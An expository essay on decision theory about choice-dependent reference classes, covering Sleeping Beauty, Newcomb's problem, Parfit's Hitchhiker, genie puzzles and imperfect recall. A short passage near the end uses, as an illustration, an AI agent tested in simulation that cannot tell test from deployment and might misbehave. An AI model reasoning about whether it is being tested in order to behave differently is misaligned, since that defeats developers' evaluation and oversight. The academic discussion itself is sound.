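# Decision-inconsistent reference classes: when the set of agents who might be you depends on your choice

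## Choosing when you cannot tell which agent you are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. In most problems, the agent is uncertain about the world, such as whether it will rain or how a coin landed. In some, the agent is also uncertain which agent it is. Several people, several copies of one person, or one person who wakes several times with no memory of the earlier wakings may all face the same choice with the same information. Your reference class consists of those who, for all you can tell, might be you, and the usual advice is to choose whatever is best on average across it. Ordinarily, the class is the same whichever option you take. Chris Leong, in the post *decision theory with f ed up reference classes* on the discussion forum LessWrong, drew attention to problems in which certain agents face the decision if you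 take one option, and different agents face it if you take another. Leong calls these problems with decision-inconsistent reference classes. In such problems, the usual advice does not settle which agents to average over.

### Expected utility, acts and policies

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. A utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, which comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the umbrella wins by 5 to 4. Now change the utilities to 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8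 for walking free and dry. The order of preference is as before, yet leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. (For simplicity, let each extra dollar or pound always add the same amount of utility, although in practice money is worth less to those who have more of it.)

An act is one choice on one occasion. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent might meet. The difference hardly matters when the agent can tell its situations apart. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied agents who cannot tell them apart. They grouped the situations in which an agent acts into information sets. The agent knows which set it is in, but not which situation within the set. A strategy, their word for a policy, assigns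 one action to each information set, and the agent takes that action every time it reaches the set. They compared the agent to an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act at different moments, an idea they credited to the mathematician Isbell. Head office has to keep its instructions simple, so it gives members in different positions the same instruction.

An instance is any agent, copy or waking moment that faces the decision, and its input is everything it perceives and remembers when it chooses. Instances with the same input cannot tell themselves apart, and a policy cannot treat them differently. Leong preferred "input" to "observation" because "observation" suggests that the situation is real, whereas a predictor may only be simulating an agent who faces it.

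### Sleeping Beauty

Uncertainty about one's own place in the world is called self-locating uncertainty. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) set out in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. After heads they wake her once, on Monday. After tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief) should she have that the coin landed heads?

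One answer is 1/2. The coin is fair, and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. Tails also has probability 1/2, so each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4. This method, called halfing, is based on the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, as Armstrong (2017) defines it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, every possible world keeps its ordinary probability, and the observer then reasons as if she were randomly chosen from the observers of her class in that world.

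The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga reached the same figure with a different argument. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would feel the same to her, so she should find them equally likely. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers don't need the result of the toss until Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night. Her credence that a fair coin will land heads tonight should be 1/2. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails, which is as likely as Tuesday with tails, so each gets 1/3. This method, called thirding, goes with the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which the observer reasons as if picked at random from all the observers who might exist, whichever world they are in.

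| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each method has an awkward consequence. A halfer who learns that it is Monday and updates in the normal way moves to a credence of 2/3 in heads (1/2 out of 3/4), even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. A thirder's credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday although, as Elga accepts, she has received no new information about the world and her reasoning has not lapsed.

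Conitzer (2015) stresses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that halfing and thirding are methods, and they yield other fractions in other examples. A thirder's credence in a result of the toss is proportional to the probability of that result times the number of wakings it brings. In the original problem, this gives heads a credence of (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3. If tails brought four wakings, thirding would give heads 1/5 and halfing would still give it 1/2. The same arithmetic applies without sleep or amnesia, as in the "incubator" version that Armstrong describes, where a coin toss determines whether one or two copies are created in identical rooms.

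### Newcomb's problem

Theories of choice also disagree about how an act should bear on the probabilities. The test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969 and named after the physicist who thought of it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one box and nothing if it forecast two. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give a version with a fallible predictor, who fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent takes one box and 0.25 if the agent takes both.

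Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Taking one box is evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000, so the evidential decision theorist takes one box.

In causal decision theory, an act's value depends only on what the act can cause. The predictor has already finished, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If x is the probability that this box is full, taking it alone is worth x × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

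On the ex ante view, we should evaluate policies from a point before anyone has received any input. An agent who could commit before the predictor started work would commit to taking one box. The answer can depend on how early that point is. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would still favour two boxes from any standpoint after the birth. A causal decision theorist can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, yet hold that the act is irrational. Followers of updateless decision theory don't separate the disposition from the act in this way, because they choose the policy with the highest ex ante value and keep to it whatever input they receive.

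Uncertainty about which agent you are can change what causal decision theory recommends. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the simulated agent and the real one have the same input, and neither knows which it is. Cooper and colleagues calculate the payoffs for a perfectly accurate predictor and even odds of being the simulated agent. Choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million if you are in the simulation, and forgoes $1,000 if you are not. Purely causal reasoning therefore favors one box, by an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

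### The recipe for a fixed class

Leong writes that when several instances share an input, you can usually settle on "a fixed set of agents who are possibly you" and average across that set. The procedure is to list every instance that has your input, work out what each would get if all of them took a given option, average those payoffs for each option, and choose the option with the highest average. For n equally likely instances, with uᵢ(X) as the payoff to instance i when the choice is X, the value of X is (u₁(X) + … + uₙ(X)) / n.

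In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that subjectively indistinguishable positions in the same possible world deserve equal credence. In his example, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of heads and affects nothing. On waking, Al should give heads 10% credence, and he should stay at 10% if he learns that he is the original. The contested claim is that he should also stay at 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Together the three claims require him to give equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate. To support the contested claim, Elga imagines that the researchers use the coin to decide which of the two wakes up. Whoever wakes knows exactly that either-or statement and seems to have learned nothing about how the coin fell. The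 principle doesn't apply across possible worlds, so it doesn't determine how to weigh Monday after heads against Monday after tails, which is where halfers and thirders disagree.

The case in Elga's title is a fixed class of two. Dr. Evil, secure in a base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message. His enemies have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message, and they will torture the duplicate unless he acts to surrender within ten minutes. Elga attaches no numbers to this, but suppose that each man cares only about himself and that the payoffs are these:

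| | Original | Duplicate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Refuse | 20 | −100 | −40 |

If he follows the recipe, he surrenders. If he were certain of being the original, he would refuse, because refusing would give him 20 and surrendering would give him 0. The exact split of credence matters little, since surrender is better whenever his credence in being the duplicate is above 2/13, or about 15%. The list of agents he might be contains the same two whatever he does, because the duplicate already exists and has already read the message.

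Each man's payoff in that example depends only on his own act. Where it depends on what the other instances do as well, it becomes important that the recipe has all of them take the option together. In a game of Conitzer's called Three Awakenings, Beauty wakes exactly three times, with no memory of earlier wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she reasons causally about the present waking and assumes that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises it from nothing to $100. So she presses Right, does the same at every waking, and leaves with $100. The recipe compares three Lefts with three Rights and selects Left, for $200. (Always pressing Left is not ratifiable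 for a causal reasoner, meaning that an instance who expects the others to follow the policy has a reason to depart from it.)

A list may also span more than one possible world, and then the weights come from halfing or thirding. Armstrong has Beauty decide, at each waking, whether to buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. If the coupon's price is £0.60, she loses £0.60 by buying at a waking after heads and gains £0.40 by buying at each waking after tails. Her average gain is 1/2 × (−0.60) + 1/2 × 0.40 = −£0.10 with a halfer's weights, and 1/3 × (−0.60) + 2/3 × 0.40, or about +£0.07, with a thirder's. The halfer will pay up to £0.50 and the thirder up to about £0.67. But a halfer who reasons evidentially may add up the gains of both tails wakings, because she will decide the same way at each. The coupon is then worth 1/2 × (−0.60) + 1/2 × 0.80 = +£0.10 to her, and her limit also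 rises to about £0.67. Armstrong holds that the right price depends on what Beauty cares about, particularly whether she adds up or averages the gains of her different wakings.

Beauty does not know how many wakings there are in the coupon problem, but the coin determines the number whether she buys or refuses. A class can therefore be uncertain and still be fixed in the sense that matters for the recipe. R(X) denotes the set of instances that receive the input if the choice made on that input is X. The class is fixed if R(X) is the same for every option X or, where chance plays a part, the same for every option given the chance outcome. Conitzer builds this condition into his definition of an "additive" game, which requires that, for each result of the toss, neither the number of wakings nor the information Beauty has at each depends on what she does. He also requires the total payoff to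 be the sum of the payoffs from separate wakings, which excludes Three Awakenings. He proves that in games meeting both conditions, a thirder who reasons causally always obtains the highest ex ante expected payout, while a halfer who reasons causally sometimes does not.

The umbrella example makes the same assumption less visibly. Rain is a state outside the chooser's control, and the chooser can describe the possible states before comparing the acts. The recipe treats membership of the reference class the same way. It lists the instances first and then evaluates the options, which works only if one can write the list before knowing which option it will be used to judge.

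## How a choice can change the set of agents who might be you

You can check whether a single list will do by writing out R(X) for each option, supposing that everyone who receives the input chooses that option. If any two lists differ for at least one chance outcome, the problem has a decision-inconsistent reference class, or a choice-dependent class for short.

The set of agents who might be you can depend on your choice even when its size does not. Suppose a predictor forecasts what two clones would do on seeing a red light, then shows the light to clone 1 if the forecast is X and to clone 2 if it is Y. One clone sees the light either way, but R(X) = {clone 1} and R(Y) = {clone 2}.

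Leong introduced the name in a post that builds on an earlier one, *The Evil Genie Puzzle*. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates the earlier post to 25 July 2018, so the name came after that. Most of the standard examples come from these two posts and the discussion around them.

### Hitchhikers and a blackmailer

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for payment on arrival. The driver can tell whether the hitchhiker will pay, and leaves behind anyone who won't. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment is 50. A hitchhiker who reaches town ends up with 950 after paying or 1,000 after refusing, and one who stays in the desert gets 0.

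The input here is being in town with the payment due. If the driver never makes a mistake, R(pay) contains the hitchhiker and R(refuse) is empty, because nobody who would refuse gets to town.

Leong was mainly interested in an imperfect version. The driver still recognises everyone who will pay, but 1% of the time gives the lift whether or not the hitchhiker will pay. Imagine 100 hitchhikers, numbered 1 to 100, and let number 100 be the one who gets a lift either way. If they all pay, all of them reach town and each has 950. If they all refuse, number 100 reaches town and has 1,000, while the other 99 have 0. So R(pay) = {1, …, 100} and R(refuse) = {100}.

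The problem can also be told with one hitchhiker and a 1% chance that the driver isn't checking. In that 1% of cases, the hitchhiker is in the class under both options. In the other 99%, R(refuse) is empty, as it is with a perfect driver. This version also has a choice-dependent class, because the two options give different classes for at least one chance outcome.

Leong observes that committing to pay has no downside if the driver never errs, because a refuser never gets the chance to keep the 50. Once the driver can err at all, paying means giving something up. Many people feel that they owe the driver the money anyway, so Leong changes the stakes to remove that feeling. In the new version, the driver rescues your entire family, then demands the execution of a random half of them. The choice has the same structure, but refusing no longer looks like ingratitude.

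In retro blackmail, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends a threat only to people who will give in to it. The input is the arrival of the threat. R(pay) contains the victim and R(refuse) is empty, as with the perfect driver. However, someone whose disposition keeps them out of the class receives no threat in the blackmail problem, while in the hitchhiker problem they die in the desert.

### Two genies

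In the Evil Genie puzzle, a genie lets you choose between a great prize (a perfect life in Leong's first version, a million dollars in the later post) and being pelted with rotten eggs. If the genie predicts that you will ask for the prize, it makes clones of you who face what seems to be the same choice. The clones also ask for the prize, and the genie tortures them. With N clones, R(prize) has N + 1 members, while R(eggs) contains only the original.

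The puzzle works only if N is large. If each member of the class is equally likely to be you and you ask for the prize, the chance that you are a clone is N/(N + 1), or 99.9% for 999 clones. If you ask for the eggs, you can be certain that you are the original and that the prize would really have been yours. You therefore have reason to regret either answer.

The Dilution Genie offers you $1,000,001 or $10. If it predicts that you will take the larger sum, it creates 999,999 clones, who also ask for the larger sum but receive $1 each. R($1,000,001) has a million members, who receive $2,000,000 between them, while R($10) has one member, who receives $10. Nobody suffers in this problem, and the clones matter only because they might be you.

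One could object that people would care about their own clones, and that an agent who does so has no reason to ask which of them it is. Leong therefore replaces the clones with semi-clones. A semi-clone makes the same decision as you in the problem, but may have grown up in another country and have a different personality and tastes. A selfish agent has much less reason to care about semi-clones, and Leong adds that they could even have murdered your family together. Semi-clones belong to the same class as you only if they have the same input when they choose, so the set-up has to keep all of you from knowing who you are.

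### Ten sleepers

A commenter who discussed the genie puzzle with Leong suggested that the same oddity could arise without clones, predictions or amnesia. In this example, researchers put ten selfish people to sleep, wake one at random and offer that person two buttons. Button 1 gives the person a mild electric shock and ends the experiment, and everyone goes home. Button 2 gives the person a candy bar, and the researchers then wake the other nine in separate rooms and offer them the buttons too. For those nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. All ten know the rules beforehand. The shock counts as −1 and the candy as +1.

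If the sleepers all favour button 1, the researchers ask only the person they woke first, who gets −1. If the sleepers all favour button 2, the researchers ask all ten. The person they woke first gets +1 and the other nine get −1 each, for a total of −8. So R(button 1) contains only the person woken first, and R(button 2) contains all ten.

Leong objected that pressing button 1 doesn't show that you woke first. Someone else may have woken before you and pressed button 2, in which case you are one of the other nine and your button does nothing. Your choice determines who is in the reference class only if the sleepers all decide alike, so the example needs them to be something like semi-clones.

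The commenter agreed, and compared the case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still by defecting. If you know that everyone else will press button 1, you can infer on waking that you are the first, and pressing button 2 then gets you candy instead of a shock. The other nine would then wake, press button 1 and come to no harm, so the group would do better than if all ten pressed the same button. A selfish sleeper whose choice is independent of the others' therefore faces a different problem, since the definition of R(X) assumes that everyone who receives the input chooses X.

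People who have not lost their memories know their own names, so strictly the ten sleepers have ten different inputs. But the class still changes if we follow only one sleeper, Alice, and consider only what she would perceive and remember. If the researchers pick Alice first, they ask her the question under either option. If they pick Bob first, they ask her only if he presses button 2. Suppose Bob is picked first and decides as Alice does. Then R(button 1) is empty and R(button 2) = {Alice}. The same holds for any other sleeper picked first, so in nine cases out of ten Alice is in the position of the hitchhiker with the perfect driver, with the other sleeper's decision in place of the driver's forecast.

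### How the class changes, and when that takes a predictor

In these problems the choice changes the class by creating instances, by waking people who would have slept on, or by letting people reach the point of decision. A choice can also change the class by altering memories. Leong described a case with 100 people in separate rooms, in which a predictor forecasts whether the person in room 1 will choose A, B or C. If the forecast is A or B, only room 1 is red. If it is C, every room is red and the other 99 people have their memories replaced with those of the person in room 1. For the input of waking in a red room, R(A) and R(B) contain one person and R(C) contains all 100. The same people exist and are awake whichever option the predictor forecasts.

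| How the class changes | Problem | Class under each option | Does it need a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating instances | Evil Genie | Prize: original and N clones. Eggs: original | No |
| Creating instances | Dilution Genie | $1,000,001: original and 999,999 clones. $10: original | No |
| Waking them | Ten sleepers | Button 1: the first to wake. Button 2: all ten | No, but their choices must be linked |
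| Letting them reach the decision | Imperfect hitchhiker | Pay: all 100. Refuse: number 100 | Yes |
| Letting them reach the decision | Perfect hitchhiker | Pay: the hitchhiker. Refuse: nobody | Yes |
| Letting them reach the decision | Retro blackmail | Pay: the victim. Refuse: nobody | Yes |
| Altering memories | Red rooms | A or B: person in room 1. C: all 100 | No |

The genies in Leong's versions are predictors, but Leong accepted that prediction is not strictly necessary. A genie could wait for the original to ask for the prize before creating the clones and asking them the same question. Prediction lets the clones exist while the original is still deciding, which makes the result more surprising. The red rooms could also work without prediction, with the repainting and the new memories coming after the first person's choice.

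The hitchhiker problems don't allow such a change. The first instance to receive a given input receives it before anyone has chosen on the basis of it, so nothing the choice later causes can remove that instance from the class. A choice can add members through its later effects, but removing the first member, and so leaving the class empty, requires something earlier that tracks what the choice would be. The driver's forecast does this for the hitchhiker, and the blackmailer's forecast does it for the victim. In the strict reading of the ten sleepers, Bob's decision does it for Alice.

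The class can also involve only one person. In the absent-minded driver problem, a standard case in the game theory of imperfect recall, two junctions look the same to the driver. He reaches the second only if he drives straight on at the first, so his class of possible positions depends on his own policy.

### Additive games

In December 2015, before Leong named the problem, Conitzer published a condition that rules out all of this. It is the first half of the definition of additive games, and it requires that Beauty's actions not change how often she wakes or what she knows each time. This amounts to requiring a fixed reference class for every input in the game.

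To keep the reference class independent of Beauty's choice, the experiment must fix what she sees at each waking as well as how many times she wakes. Suppose the researchers always wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. The room is white on Monday, and they paint it red before Tuesday if she pressed Left. Two of her wakings are in a white room if she presses Right, but only one is if she presses Left. Her choice therefore changes the reference class for the white-room input, even though she wakes twice either way.

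The definition's other condition is that payoffs add up, so changing Beauty's action at one waking must change the total by the same amount whatever she does at the others. Conitzer discusses a game by the philosopher James Shaw that meets the condition on wakings but not the one on payoffs. Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two, she gets $200 for having pressed Left on Monday or $100 for having pressed Right on Monday.

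A thirder gives credence 1/5 to heads, 1/5 to Monday after tails and 3/5 to the later days after tails. Suppose she reasons causally and assumes that her other choices all match each other. If the others are all Left, her expected payout is $160 for pressing Left now and $180 for pressing Right. If the others are all Right, it is $180 for Left and $200 for Right. She therefore presses Right in either case and ends with $200, although always pressing Left would pay $250 on average. A changing reference class cannot explain this shortfall, because the coin alone determines how often she wakes. Conitzer attributes it to the difficulty of coordinating with one's past and future selves.

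In additive games that difficulty disappears. The proof that causal thirders always do best in them is short, and it shows where the fixed class does its work. For each waking v, let P(v) be the probability of the toss result that leads to it, and let π(v, a) be what the action a contributes to the total payout at that waking. Beauty takes the same action at every waking with the same input. The part of her ex ante payout that depends on this action is

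S(a) = Σ P(v) × π(v, a),

where the sum runs over all wakings with that input. Since payoffs are additive, the best policy is to choose, for each input separately, the action with the highest S(a).

When a thirder wakes, her credence that she is at waking v is P(v)/N, where N is the expected number of wakings with her input, which is the sum of P(v) over those wakings. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, N = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2, so each waking gets credence 1/3. On waking, she therefore calculates the expected payoff of action a as S(a)/N. She cannot affect N, so dividing every action's score by it doesn't change their ranking. The action that looks best to her on waking is therefore the one the best policy prescribes.

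Conitzer uses a game to show that halfers have no such guarantee. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and presses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 3 at the heads waking and nothing after tails. Right pays 2 at each tails waking and nothing after heads. A halfer who reasons causally values Left at 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and Right at 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she presses Left. Over the whole experiment, however, always pressing Left earns an average of 1.5, while always pressing Right earns 1/2 × (2 + 2) = 2. Her credences give too little weight to the tails wakings because she divides the probability of tails between them.

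Evidential reasoning kept the halfer from choosing badly in the coupon problem, but it does not always do so. Conitzer describes a coin that is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes once in situation 1 after heads, once in situation 2 after tails, and once in each after edge. Pressing Left pays 3 at a waking after heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each waking after edge. Always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 3 = 2, while always pressing Right has one of 1/3 × 4, or about 1.33. When an evidential halfer wakes in situation 1, she gives heads and edge a credence of 1/2 each. Because the two situations are symmetrical, she takes pressing Right as evidence that she also presses it in situation 2. She therefore calculates an expected payoff of 1/2 × 4 = 2 for Right and only 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for Left, so she presses Right.

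Evidential reasoning can also make thirders choose wrongly. In the game where Left pays 3 after heads, raising that payoff to 5 makes always pressing Left the best policy, with an expected payoff of 2.5 against 2 for always pressing Right. But an evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or about 1.67, and Right at 2/3 × (2 + 2), or about 2.67, so she presses Right. She has counted the extra tails waking twice, once in her credence and once in adding up the payoffs.

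Each of these games has a fixed reference class. If the class can change, the proof of the theorem fails at the step where N drops out. Suppose Beauty always wakes on Monday. Pressing Left pays 3 and ends the experiment. Pressing Right pays 2 and leads to a second waking with the same input, after which the experiment ends whatever she presses.

| Policy | Wakings (N) | Total payout (S) | Payout per waking (S/N) |
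|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always Right | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Always pressing Right earns more money in total, but always pressing Left earns more per waking. Dividing the total by the number of wakings, N, doesn't change which policy ranks higher when N is the same for both. Here N differs and dividing by it reverses the ranking, so Beauty has to know whether she wants the larger total or the larger average before she can say which policy is better.

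The restriction also applies to a well-known argument about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer infers from his theorem that a thirder who reasons causally is safe from Dutch books if she knows from the start which bets she will face and always meets the same bet when she has the same information. Her betting must also have no effect on her later wakings or on the outcomes of her other bets. She could refuse every bet and lose nothing, so accepting bets that guarantee a loss could not maximise her expected payout. This argument does not apply if the bookmaker wakes her again whenever she accepts, because her betting then affects her later wakings.

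Conitzer allows that some natural class of games other than additive ones might favour halfers, though he doubts it would be as compelling. He also considers relaxing the condition on wakings, and finds that even a partial relaxation is hard. Even if the coin still determines how many times Beauty wakes, her actions may affect what she knows later. An action could then be valuable mainly because it gives her better information for later choices. These indirect benefits might depend on one another even when the direct payoffs add up, so the coordination problem from Three Awakenings could return.

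## How often real choices change the set

Leong thinks choice-dependent reference classes are close to universal, even though few people will ever meet a genie or take a drug that erases a morning. Small acts can have large effects over time (the butterfly effect), the future may be very long, and people in it may simulate their past. Leong concludes that almost any decision, even whether to carry an umbrella, changes the reference class. If so, the recipe for a fixed class almost never strictly applies.

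The claim needs three premises: small acts change who exists later, some later agents will have exactly the input you have now, and your present act affects which agents those are. Strong arguments support the first premise. The second is much more doubtful, though anyone who accepts it can easily accept the third.

### Small acts change who is born

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, claims that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did. A child conceived even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have come from a different sperm cell, and a month later the egg would have been different too. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Parfit argues that people marry different partners and have children at different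 times under different social policies. The effect spreads until, after one or two centuries, the community contains nobody who would have been born under both of two policies. He asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, extend this to a drive to the supermarket. The car slightly delays or speeds up other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to affect which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. Anyone born as a result will disturb other conceptions, so the changes multiply.

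They accept that a single drive may not alter a conception directly. They estimate that, if people have one child each on average, an act has probably altered a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives. This estimate looks conservative, because a life of 75 years has about 27,400 days, and at one child per life, affecting that many days would alter one conception on average. They add that a slightly different day probably changes the days after it, in which case one drive could eventually affect whole lifetimes.

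The butterfly effect comes from chaos theory, which MacAskill and Mogensen call a red herring here. Systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to their starting conditions, and chaotic systems often keep a stable large-scale pattern. The facts about conception are enough to support the first premise.

However, they show only that your act changes the population. Someone born in 2200 because you drove to the shop has different memories and sees different things, so they can tell they are not you. Your act changes the payoffs if you care about such people, but R(X) stays the same.

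### Later beings with your input

The usual reason for expecting later beings who closely resemble us is the simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. He argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can run such simulations run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Leong's claim requires only some chance that somebody will run the simulations, so it can hold even if the third possibility is false.

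Even then, having experiences like ours is different from having your exact input. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, recommends that people reason from everything they remember, including their taste in music and their opinion of rice pudding. Unless the universe is enormous, a second person with all the same memories is very unlikely to exist by chance. So a simulator who filled a computer with typical people of our century would almost certainly not produce anyone with your input. To do that, the simulator would have to reconstruct you in particular, from far more detailed records than most people leave.

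One could widen the class to include everyone with roughly your kind of experience. Bostrom supports this kind of reasoning with a principle of indifference, under which your credence in being simulated should equal the proportion of such people who are simulated. The principle applies only when you have no information about which of them you are. Weatherson objects in *Are You a Sim?* that anyone with particular information about whether they belong to a group should go by that information, not the group's size. A wider class includes people whose memories differ from yours, and those memories are such information. The objection is weaker for exact copies, which perceive and remember the same things as you.

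Suppose a later civilisation may simulate this moment of your life. Your act affects who will be alive to decide whether to run the simulation, and how many times. Even a tiny probability of one extra simulation makes the reference class depend on your choice.

So Leong is right, strictly by the definition, about anyone who gives some probability to simulations of exactly their present moment. But when the condition fails only because of a one-in-a-billion possibility, that failure is little help in deciding how to choose. It is more useful to ask when more likely possibilities change the class, and how large a change must be to affect the decision.

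### Choices that recur because the agent forgets

People rarely receive the same input twice, because the second time they remember the first. An agent that forgets can receive the same input many times, and what it chooses once may determine how often it faces the same choice again.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this absentmindedness. In its extended version of the absent-minded driver, the driver can pass three junctions that look the same. He gets 6 if he drives straight on twice and exits at the third junction, and nothing otherwise. If he drives on with probability c at each junction, his expected payoff is 6c²(1 − c), which is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 8/9. The reference class changes with his policy because he faces the choice 1 + c + c² times on average: once if he always exits, three times if he always drives on, and about 2.1 times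 under the best policy.

Other forms of forgetting do not change the set. Tewolde and colleagues also describe a footballer taking a penalty, who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks. By the second choice she has forgotten the first, and she can score only if the two match. She makes each choice exactly once whatever she does, so her first choice affects only her payoff.

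Tewolde and colleagues argue that designers of AI agents often have reasons to make them forgetful, or to build them in ways that have the same effect. One example is a driving assistant that intervenes when the human driver makes a serious mistake but, for privacy reasons, may not store information about the driver. If its interventions make the driver more careful, it will face such situations less often, so its reference class depends on its policy.

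They also mention developers who test an agent in simulation to make sure it will be trustworthy in the real world, where it must act without knowing how it acted in the test. Suppose the test and the real task give the agent the same input, and the developers release only agents that behave well. Then R(behave well) contains both the test instance and the released one, while R(misbehave) contains only the test instance. If the developers release the agent whatever it does, the class is the same for both choices.

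### Selection before the choice

Like software developers, employers and lenders decide in advance whom to put in a position of trust, and so does the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Whether such selection changes the reference class depends on what the forecast responds to.

If a lender can tell in an interview whether an applicant would repay, someone who would default never gets a loan, so R(default) is empty and R(repay) contains the borrower. If the lender looks only at income and postcode, the applicant's decision to repay doesn't affect whether he gets the loan, so the class is fixed. His decision may still be evidence about how people in his postcode behave, and therefore about how the lender treats them. Real screening is presumably somewhere between the two, and changes the class to the extent that it detects what the particular applicant would do.

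In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmailer who selects victims by predicting, with great accuracy, who will pay. A victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, once. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is closely related to updateless decision theory. An agent who follows it considers what would happen if the theory recommended each option. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive a threat. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the victim has already been blackmailed and cannot change that by refusing.

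Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better, because it depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better, but if we also count people who never received one, those who would refuse may do better. The first measure averages only over the class of threatened people, so it leaves out anyone whose disposition to refuse kept them from being threatened.

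### Prediction by simulation

If a predictor works by simulating you, you may be the simulation, as in the version of Newcomb's problem that Cooper and colleagues worked out. Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that any reliable predictor would have to run a copy of you, and he would take one box for that reason. He reasons that you could base your choice of boxes on anything about yourself, so a predictor who can foresee that choice must be able to foresee everything else about you. In his example, someone thinks of a counsellor named Andrew, a summer camp and a candy bar, counts 27 letters, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

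A commenter objected that the predictor only has to predict the choice of boxes, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any part, if you wanted it to. The commenter then pointed out that once Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor would only need to check whether someone knew and accepted it. That seems right for people with settled views about Newcomb's problem, and the predictor might not need anything like a copy of them.

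Neal reached the same idea independently, in a paper that he says the journal *Mind* rejected about twenty years before 2006. His version assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently accurate simulation of your thoughts is a conscious being. Someone who rejects that view can be sure of being the original, so their reference class has only one member. Neal adds that the necessary brain measurements are far beyond current technology, and perhaps impossible if quantum effects matter to how the brain works.

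Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, distinguishes this kind of predictor from one that could exist today. Evidential decision theory favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005, and a predictor could exceed that using statistics on how different categories of people choose. It might know, for instance, that philosophy students mostly take both boxes. Such a predictor would not create a second you, and Neal argues that you should take both boxes against it.

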